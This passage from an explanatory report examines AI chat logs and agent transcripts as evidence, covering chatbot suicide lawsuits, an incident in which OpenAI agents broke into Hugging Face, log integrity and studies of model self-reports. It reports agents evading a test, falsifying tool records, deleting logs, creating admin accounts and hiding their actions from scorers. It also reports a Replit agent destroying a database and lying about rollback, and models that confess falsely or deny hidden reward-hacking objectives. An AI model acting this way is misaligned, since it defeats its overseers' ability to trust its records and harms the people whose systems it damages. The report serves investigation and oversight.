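A change in a user's behavior after a policy change doesn't prove that the policy caused it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content on February 12, 2025. It also alleges that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. The log can prove that the increase happened, and OpenAI's records can date the policy change, but a worsening illness could have produced the same increase on its own. Comparing many users before and after February 12 would be a better test, but only OpenAI has the data for it.

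Adam's mother told *The New York Times* that his grades had improved and that he was looking forward to returning to school. A photograph from the weeks before his death shows him with a big smile. Yet according to the complaint, 67% of his conversations with ChatGPT included mental health themes. Both could be true if Adam told ChatGPT what he hid from everyone else. Despair would then have taken up less of his life than the log suggests, but more than his family remembers. The quoted messages also don't explain why Adam died in April after telling ChatGPT that he planned to die in August.

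No jury verdict in *Raine* has been reported. OpenAI has announced that a court coordinated mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the proceeding included 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026. On the same day, KQED described families who did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

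### When a false statement is part of the harm

One of the coordinated cases depends on what ChatGPT allegedly told a user about its own safety system. Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025, and his mother, Karen Enneking, is suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary of the complaint by her lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT had told Joshua his chat would be escalated for police intervention if he gave comprehensive details of an imminent plan. It says he spent hours on the day he died giving those details as a cry for help. Nobody came, and the lawyers allege that no system of human review existed.

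If this is right, the false statement could have done harm even if every other reply had been harmless, because a person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. The log would be very good evidence that ChatGPT made the statement and of how long before Joshua's death it did. As with the advice about a dose of medicine, the hearsay rule should not be an obstacle.

To prove that the statement was false, the family needs OpenAI's records of how it reviewed conversations in August 2025. Those records might show that no review existed, as the lawyers allege, or that a review system existed and missed this chat. The log cannot show which is true, because a model may invent its description of its company's procedures. The promise in the log, which Joshua allegedly trusted, is therefore not enough to prove that OpenAI had a system for calling the police.

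The family would also have to show that Joshua believed ChatGPT. His later messages could be strong evidence of this if, for example, he asked whether anyone had read the chat yet or how long the police would take. The evidence would be weaker if he gave the details only because ChatGPT kept asking for them. Even clear proof that he believed ChatGPT would not show whether he would have called someone if it had told him that nobody was coming.

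### What could the company have foreseen?

A log can show that a warning sign reached a company's computers without showing that anyone noticed it. In *Raine*, the complaint reports that 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Adam's final image, which the complaint presents as the clearest sign of danger, scored 0%. If OpenAI's system produced these scores at the time, they are evidence of what it detected and what it missed. If someone ran the messages through the same tool after Adam's death, they show only what the tool could detect. In either case, evidence that an employee knew would have to come from review notes or testimony.

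According to TIME, the family's lawyers will also have to show that OpenAI knew of its product's risks and disregarded them. Adam's chats cannot establish that, so the complaint cites OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. On self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a success rate of 100% in what appear to have been single-question tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after Adam died. The family would need internal records to show that the company knew of the weakness earlier.

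Foreseeability is harder to establish when the user harms someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

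The log is directly relevant to the first argument. If the shooter described the plan to ChatGPT, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have known. If the shooter asked questions that many harmless people also ask, the log would help OpenAI, even if those questions look sinister now.

Hindsight can make an attack seem more predictable than it was. Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot and one in 10,000 asks a series of questions like an attacker's. If one of those 1,000 people carries out an attack, the chance that any particular person in the group would do so was one in 1,000, but someone who reads the attacker's log afterwards already knows which person it was. If only 20 people had named a place and a date, and the attacker was among them, the chance would have been one in 20, and a failure to act would be much harder to defend. To judge how predictable the attack was,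 an investigator needs to know how often other users wrote similar things, which the attacker's log cannot show.

The duty to warn is mainly a question of law. American courts generally do not require a party to control another person's conduct, or to warn of it, unless the party has a special relationship with that person or with the victim. On a motion to dismiss, the judge normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The court could therefore dismiss the lawsuit without testing what the log proves.

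### Questions to put to an excerpt

An excerpt from a conversation log can leave out earlier messages that a reader needs to understand it. In one message quoted in the Raine complaint, Adam wrote "like you said", referring to an earlier reply that the quoted exchange leaves out, so a reader can't tell from that exchange whether he had understood the reply correctly. An investigator should read back at least to where the subject first came up, and then forward past the end of the excerpt.

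**Which version of the model wrote it?** The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about an update released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, but to show that, the family would need evidence about the versions Adam used.

**What memory was loaded?** According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". If those notes were in the model's input on a particular night, the model had that information when it replied. If they were not, OpenAI was storing facts about a child at risk that its model did not receive when they mattered. These would be different faults, but the visible chat could look the same in both cases.

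**What other accounts and sources did the user have?** A complete log of one account doesn't cover the user's other accounts, other companies' chatbots, web searches, forums or conversations with friends. OpenAI could cite such sources to argue that the user would have found the same information or encouragement elsewhere, and if there were none, a family could argue that the chatbot was the main influence. The user's phone and browser history may help show which argument is right, and investigators should secure both before anyone resets or replaces the devices.

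## How can a log be incomplete or false?

The two sides in *Raine* dispute what the log means but largely accept that it is accurate. In other investigations, a log may lack entries, contain entries that were false from the start, or have been changed later. Investigators had to consider all three possibilities after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to falsify the records of their actions.

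### The incident and the evidence

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but from July 8 they exchanged messages through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

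Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without the break-in. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Many therefore looked for ways to make their transcripts show a legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting their flags.

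Three people carried out the outside investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They planned one two-day visit to OpenAI's premises but made three visits, six days in all, because the data they first received had large gaps.

They relied on two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, to which agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. The raw copy had about 1.2 million entries, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

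### How much was missing?

The first transcripts OpenAI supplied left out most of the attack. The company had collected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. METR therefore warned in an early draft that it could be missing important events. The transcripts alone would have given little sign that others were missing. The investigators could measure the gap only because the board was a second record of the same events, made by a different system.

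For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address. The investigators then sampled 100 messages, leaving out files, and had AI agents search for the origin of each:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the tool call | 6 |
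| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that agents in this set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts record only a bit over 90% of it. So the investigators had nearly all the right agents, but many of those agents' records had pieces missing. The sample was fairly small, and with 93 successes out of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

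The test also could not detect messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on Artifactory during the period. The investigators' impression was similar, but they did not check the figure carefully. They also found agents sharing files through outside services, though apparently not often.

Most of the transcripts lack at least a small part of the agent's activity. Some stop too early. In one case, a program that an agent had started posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Other transcripts have gaps because the agent's container, the isolated virtual computer it worked on, reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. One agent noted in its chain of thought that it did not remember sending messages it had written.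 An investigator with only that transcript would not have found those messages either.

The record of how the behaviour began is much less complete. Agents had been using an earlier message board since May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company rebuilt Artifactory in early July, which cleared that board as a side effect. OpenAI says in its technical report that it preserved the old storage, so the messages may still exist. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

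The transcripts also had only an approximate start and end time for each run, with no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours.

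This test probably makes the method look better than it is, because the known times tend to cluster together. The estimates are good enough to show on which day the attack grew, but they may not show which of two agents made a discovery first. One falsified record appeared to date from before the message board existed. METR thinks a wrong time or a misordered transcript may explain this. Another weakness is that the known times came from tool results, the part of the record that agents learned to falsify. The investigators discarded times that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end.

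### Records that were false when written

At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contain false tool-call records that agents created on purpose. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should display the word REAL and then pause, but the recorded result is SPOOFTEST, with no pause. All the cases METR found were small tests like this one and easy to notice. The investigators found no transcript in which an agent had used the technique to stage a convincing solution, although the agents were working towards that.

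The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the investigators know that the AI classifier they used for the count missed some cases, including a test by the agent that had founded the message board. More agents were interested in tampering than succeeded at it. At least 20% clearly expressed interest in their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria came to around 50%.

False entries of this kind would pass several checks that courts apply to computer records. The software that stored the transcript received SPOOFTEST and stored SPOOFTEST, so it worked correctly. An engineer could truthfully describe how it worked, and a copy of the file would have the same hash as the original. The record became false before the result reached the storage software.

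OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Yet METR found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI counts only changes that could have affected a score. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the difference. Unless OpenAI explains it, METR's examples deserve more weight than OpenAI's assurance because they are more specific.

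### Could the agents have edited the logs later?

Many agents also tried to remove older entries, especially those showing that they had seen a flag they had not earned. They edited and deleted log files on their own virtual computers, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate system. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the files they could reach were probably not the ones a scorer would use. METR found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcripts or deleted anything from the message board.

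The investigators could not rule out tampering, mainly because OpenAI collected some of the evidence late. Its agents continued to break into the company's own systems after July 13, and by July 19 they had administrator access to the computers that ran Artifactory. A security alert that day started OpenAI's investigation, and the company copied the message board on July 20. According to OpenAI, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created early on July 20. An agent with administrator access could probably have altered or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board.

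METR considers it unlikely that agents did so, partly because they had little reason to. It also argues against hidden falsification in the transcripts themselves. The tests it found were crude, and falsification that left no trace would have been far more sophisticated. If agents had got that far, the investigators would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This argument is good for the days up to July 13 but much weaker for the following week, because the investigators had no transcripts of the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems.

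### What the written reasoning added

The agents put great effort into changing the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in changing the record of their reasoning. METR searched all the transcripts for agents considering how to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of it. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators aren't sure why the agents ignored their reasoning record. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so the models may not have learned to treat reasoning as something a scorer reads.

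The agents' written reasoning made the tampering much easier to find. Agents wrote down their plans to create false records, and after a successful test they often remarked that it had worked. The investigators could check this reasoning against the false result in the same transcript, so they didn't need to assume that such reasoning is generally reliable.

The reasoning was also the main evidence of motive. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have both motives, but the analyst judged the scorer to be the main interest for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. OpenAI, however, describes the search for solutions online as a primary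 driver of the incident. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a record of an earlier attempt could help with either aim. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, so the percentages are rough.

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none in which an agent told one. When agents reasoned about concealment, they nearly always reasoned about automated checks and rarely about people.

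### A model that nobody could run, and analysts that made mistakes

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted research access to it. This was a sensible response to a model that had just broken into another company's systems, but it meant the investigators could not run the model. They therefore could not replay the events with one element changed, for example to test whether the agents would still have falsified records if their instructions had stated that no scorer would read the transcripts. They also could not ask the model for its own account of what happened.

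Before the investigation began, METR had asked for more access than the investigators received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what it wanted: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to run every model involved. The investigators received nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how its behaviour arose in training.

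Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Sol was the other model involved in the incident, and its copies made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR describes several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

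Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked by the investigators to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

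The investigators did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. Anyone with the transcript can confirm that it contains the word SPOOFTEST where REAL should be, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends much more on Sol, because it assumes that Sol recognised deception. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check, though that model might have had some of the same weaknesses.

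### Who set the terms?

Critics of the investigation objected that OpenAI had too much control over it. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems. The agreement covered seven questions, but not whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. Some critics argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, since the investigators' future access depends on the company's goodwill.

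The investigators concede part of this, writing that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions on the questions they were allowed to examine. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions except where they note them. They do note that OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, while their private report had over a hundred. They also point out that OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data.

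These terms were better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026, the investigators secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, even if OpenAI redacted other material.

Their reply is more convincing about what the report contains than about what it omits. OpenAI left in the finding about falsified records when it reviewed the report, even though that finding fits poorly with the company's own assurance, so it evidently did not remove everything unwelcome. Hiding an agent completely would also have been difficult, because OpenAI would have had to remove the agent's messages from the board as well as its transcript. But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on the company's word that the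 transcripts were unredacted. Nobody outside the company can judge the answers to questions that the agreement excluded.

OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR says the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw, but without the wording, readers cannot check this or see whether anything else in the prompt might have encouraged the agents to cheat.

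### Keeping records outside the agent's reach

Some of the best evidence about the attack came from outside OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder. The agents had gained high-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so these records were not entirely safe from tampering. But to hide the connection, the agents would have had to make matching changes at more than one company.

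A company that runs agents can arrange similar protection in advance, most simply by sending each log entry to a separate system where the agent can't change or delete it. OpenAI's transcripts had some of this protection, which is why the agents achieved nothing by editing the files on their own virtual computers. However, a separate system doesn't ensure that the entries are true, because it also preserves any false tool results sent to it.

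To catch a false result, a company needs a second record from the place where the action takes effect, and someone has to compare the two. In the storage case, the file system could keep its own log of every command it carries out. Suppose the agent had falsified its record of the deletion:

| Time | Agent's transcript | File system's own log |
|---|---|---|
| 18:01 | Listed the folder; 50 names returned | Listed the folder; 50 names returned |
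| 18:02 | Listed the folder again; 50 names returned | Deleted the folder; 212 files removed |

The transcript looks normal by itself, but comparing it with the second row reveals a problem. The comparison works only if both logs identify the same run, their clocks roughly agree, and the second log doesn't get its information from the agent or any software the agent can control. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove falsification, since network failures and repeated requests can make two unfalsified logs disagree.

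### A hash chain with three entries

A true log also needs protection against later changes, including changes by the company that keeps it. One method is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

A toy hash chain starts with the number 7. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits.

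| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Folder listed: 50 names returned | 7 × 31 + 50 = 267 | 267 |
| 2. Folder deleted: 212 files removed | 267 × 31 + 212 = 8,489 | 489 |
| 3. Customer notified: 1 message sent | 489 × 31 + 1 = 15,160 | 160 |

Suppose someone later changes 212 to 12 to make the loss look smaller. Entry 2 should then have the hash 289, which doesn't match the stored 489. If the person also changes that stored hash to 289, entry 3 should have the hash 960, which doesn't match the stored 160.

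An editor could recalculate every hash to the end of the chain, and the new chain would be consistent. The only way to detect this is to keep a copy of the original final hash, 160, where the editor cannot reach it. For example, the company could send it to the customer or an auditor. This outside copy is called an anchor.

An anchor is also needed to show that the end of a log is missing. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still have the correct hashes, 267 and 489, and the chain contains no sign that a third existed. Anyone who has the anchor knows that the chain should end in 160. An anchor protects only the entries made before it, so a company that sends one every hour could still lose or rewrite up to an hour of entries without detection.

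A hash chain cannot show that an entry was false when the software wrote it. Suppose the agent had made the tool report 12 deleted files when the real number was 212. The hashes would have been 267, 289 and 960 from the beginning, and the anchor would have been 960, so every check would have succeeded. A hash chain would also have preserved SPOOFTEST unchanged.

The toy rule is also too weak for real use. If someone changes 212 to 1,212, the hash of entry 2 is still 489. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that finding two entries with the same hash is not feasible.

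Hashes also don't show who wrote an entry. This problem arose on the agents' message board, where any agent could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding digital signatures. According to METR, 19 agents published keys for checking signatures and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever held the key, but only the agent's first post connected that key to its name. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

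### Forged screenshots

Most people who complain about a chatbot have only a screenshot, which is much easier to falsify than a transcript or hash chain. Anyone can edit the words in an image, or change the text on a web page before capturing it, so a screenshot can show a reply that no model wrote.

A genuine screenshot can mislead as well. A user could ask a chatbot to repeat a shocking sentence and then crop out the request.

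The best check is again a record that the person offering the evidence does not control, which for a chatbot is usually the company's copy of the conversation. A user who reports a harmful reply should therefore note the account and the time, and keep the original chat as well as the screenshot. A file exported from the account contains more than a screenshot, but the user can edit that too, so an investigator should compare it with the company's copy.

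If the company finds no such conversation, the screenshot may be a forgery. Or the company may have deleted the chat when its usual retention period ended, or searched the wrong account. A failed search could provide the initial evidence of forgery that draft Rule 901(c) would require, but only if the company could show that it would still have the conversation if it had taken place.

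## What happens when a model is asked to explain what it did?

A model asked on Tuesday to explain a deletion it made on Monday has no stored memory of its reasons. It writes a new answer from the text it receives, which ends with the question, so the wording of the question influences the explanation. When the records have gaps, the model's part in the events can therefore make it seem a better witness than it is.

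### Reporting a choice that never existed

A model asked to explain what it did can describe a decision it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open-weight models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers that ranged across the ten from run to run. The text before that question was identical in every run, so no run could have held its own secret choice, and the models made the choice only when they answered.

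When the text stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, so they could report a choice very reliably if it was in their input. In another version, the choice was made at random and the software added it to the conversation. The models then kept to that choice in about 99% of cases, and their explanations followed it too.

The same thing could happen in the storage case. Suppose that on Monday the model's probabilities favoured deleting only the drafts, but random sampling selected the command to delete the whole folder. On Tuesday that command would be in the model's input, and the model could write a sensible reason for it, even though it was selected only by chance.

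The experiment does not rule out all self-knowledge. When the same model reads the same text again, it repeats much of the same internal computation, and its answer could in principle draw on that. Experiments on introspection are needed to test whether it does. A newer version of the model computes something different from the same text, so it would be explaining another model's conduct even if it wrote "I".

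### Three questions about one deletion

The customer could have asked about the Harbour folder in several ways on Tuesday. These answers are invented, but a model might give replies like them.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What happened to the Harbour folder? | I deleted the whole folder because I took "old drafts" to mean everything in it. |
| Why did you ignore my instruction and destroy my contracts? | I went beyond what you asked. I should have checked with you first, and I failed to. |
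| I probably worded that badly. Is that why it happened? | Yes. The request did not say which files to keep, so I cleared the folder. |

All three answers fit the transcript, because it contains the delete command and the customer's request. They differ over who was at fault, and the second and third blame the party that the question suggested. None mentions the standing order to free up space or the list that stopped at fifty names. If the customer's lawyer asked the second question and the company's lawyer asked the third, each could get a helpful admission from the same model.

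An investigator should save the exact question with every answer. Asking each wording of the question in a separate copy of the conversation also helps, because it keeps the first answer out of the input for the second. A detail that appears under every wording probably comes from the record, though anything missing from the record may be missing from all the answers.

### The Replit agent's account of its own mistake

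In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Tom's Hardware reports that, when pressed, the agent said it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment".

That reply contains no cause an engineer could check. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more informative response. According to Fortune (2025), Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, which suggests that an agent doing development work could previously reach live data.

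The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback also reversed database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but then reported that the rollback had worked, in posts quoted in a news story on the AI Incident Database. Fortune also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual.

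Someone who trusted the agent might have given up on the data. Lemkin found the error because the claim was about a product feature he could try. There was no similar way to test the agent's claim that it had "panicked".

### Grok's explanations of its suspension

The social media platform X briefly suspended the account of xAI's chatbot Grok on August 11, 2025, and Grok gave conflicting reasons when users asked why. Some replies attributed the suspension to its statements that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, while another cited X's rules on hateful conduct, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* BOOM found a French reply that attributed it to posts quoting crime statistics by race, and a Portuguese one that suggested bugs or mass reports. Grok told a reporter from the AFP news agency that an update in July had loosened its filters,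 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*.

One reply denied that any suspension had happened and called a screenshot of it fake. The suspension was real, so a user who relied on that reply would have rejected evidence of a real event. Asking a chatbot is therefore a poor way to authenticate a screenshot.

X's staff or systems suspended the account, so Grok could have information about the reasons only if someone had added it to Grok's training data or input. Elon Musk, who owns both companies, wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended" and called the suspension "just a dumb error", without identifying the error. *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), an AFP story carried by The Standard, reported that there was no official explanation, although Gizmodo wrote that X had cited "inappropriate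 posts". The cause is still unclear. Anyone who saw only one of Grok's replies would have had a confident explanation and no sign that other users had received different ones.

### An apology that a user requested

A few months later, several news organisations reported a generated reply as if it were a statement from xAI. Grok had produced a sexualised image of two young girls on December 28, 2025, and a later post on its account expressed deep regret and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. According to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), Grok had generated that post at a user's request, and xAI itself had been silent for days.

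Grok wrote the apology after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology note", and it wrote a "defiant non-apology" when another user asked for one. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, another Ars Technica article, points out that many in the media used the remorseful version. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* documents that Newsweek's headline announced that Grok had apologised, and that CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. xAI answered press enquiries with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Readers of the headlines could easily have believed that xAI had accepted responsibility and started repairs, though the company had confirmed neither.

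Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) calls such reporting a lie. That seems too harsh, because the same account had also carried what looked like real company statements. In July 2025 it posted an apology, apparently from xAI, for antisemitic replies (Ha, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, 2025). Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a post is a company statement or the model's reply to a user. A reporter can usually find out by looking for a user's request above the post and asking the company whether an employee approved the words.

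### How much do leading questions matter?

Small changes in the wording of a question can have a large effect on a model's answer. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models about 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat. Adding "right?" to a statement changed agreement by up to 32 percentage points in either direction, depending on the model, and newer models tended to resist it. Adding "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45, by 19.6 points on average. A hesitant suggestion such as "You misread my request, maybe?" could therefore be more leading than an insistent one. However, these were yes-or-no questions of taste, with no record to consult, and "maybe?" also makes the statement easier to accept.

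*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) came closer to an investigation by telling models something false about what they had just done. Fifteen models compared two pieces of text, chose the better one and gave their reasons. The experimenter then thanked each model for choosing the other text and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 criticised Response A as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told that it had preferred Response A.

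Some models accepted the false statement more often when their first answer contained only the chosen letter and no written reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 51.7% of these trials, compared with 1.5% when its reasons were included, though six models still detected it nearly every time. An agent may therefore be easier to mislead about what it did if its earlier reasoning is no longer in its input.

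Models gave way far more often when the experimenter openly pressured them than when the experimenter calmly misstated their choice. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pushed the model to change it, thirteen models gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. People can also be misled about their own choices. Wu secretly swapped the chosen text in 200 trials with 50 participants, who failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

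### False confessions and false denials

A model can also confess falsely. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put a list of yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked about a "secret objective". The researchers counted the yes as a false confession because nobody had trained this version to have such an objective.

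They put the same questions to a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how a scoring model rates answers. For eleven of the questions, a truthful yes would have revealed this hidden objective or the behaviour that went with it. The model answered no to eight of them, including the question of whether its training had taught it to exploit such flaws. It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective of taking over the world. An investigator who asked only about world domination would have obtained a false confession and missed the model's actual hidden objective.

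Models differ greatly in how often they confess falsely. When asked about four behaviours that none of the models had learned, Llama confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, while two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

A model's detailed confession may be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes an example from a control model, which was trained on the output of a harmless model. When asked directly about its goals, the control model described specific, sinister-sounding ones about user engagement and data collection. These goals matched none of the hidden behaviours in the study, and the wording of the question largely determined their details. Police interviewers face a similar problem when a suspect repeats facts that the interviewer has mentioned. Details are stronger evidence if the question did not contain them and a separate record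 confirms them.

Denial may be more common when the conduct is embarrassing. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from abstract descriptions of situations. Their answers about themselves had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). They understated harmful behaviour, and on two of the tests they denied it nearly every time. Asking them how AI assistants in general would behave removed most of the understatement. These were predictions, so the result may not fully apply to a model that can read the transcript.

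Researchers can also plant a known cause and then ask the model about it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning, such as a worry about the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience. If the model then left Einstein out of its answer, they asked why. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it attributed the omission to the planted thought. They classed other replies as fabricated if they gave a different, incorrect cause, and as evasive if they gave none. As the title indicates, the models tended not to disclose. Investigators of a real incident can rarely sort replies this way, because nobody knows the true cause in advance.

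### Asking for facts instead of reasons

Models do much better when the answer is in the record. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked coding agents 4,799 factual questions about their own runs, such as which test scripts they had created. With the full record available, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. An observer model reading the same record scored 92.7%, while one with only the agents' routine reports scored 52%. It therefore makes sense to ask an agent direct questions about events, or to ask another model that has the complete transcript.

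Routine reports also contain claims that the record does not support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one such claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. A separate analysis covered 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The most common problem was overstated success, but 25 claims presented a guess about a technical cause as established. One agent blamed silent audio on a particular component, although none of its tests had isolated that component. In 56 of the 395 cases, the researchers could not tell from the records what had gone wrong with the original claim, even though the agent had withdrawn or corrected it.

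Some agents report failure honestly. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small Qwen model attempted programming tasks with contradictory tests, so it could not succeed honestly. It did not hide the failure in any of 36 runs. In nine of them, it edited the contradictory test and declared the task done, but it disclosed the edit in its report. Other models were less honest in *The Agent Knew* (2026), where 5% to 71% of reports after a knowing rule violation were false, depending on the model.

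### Training a model to confess

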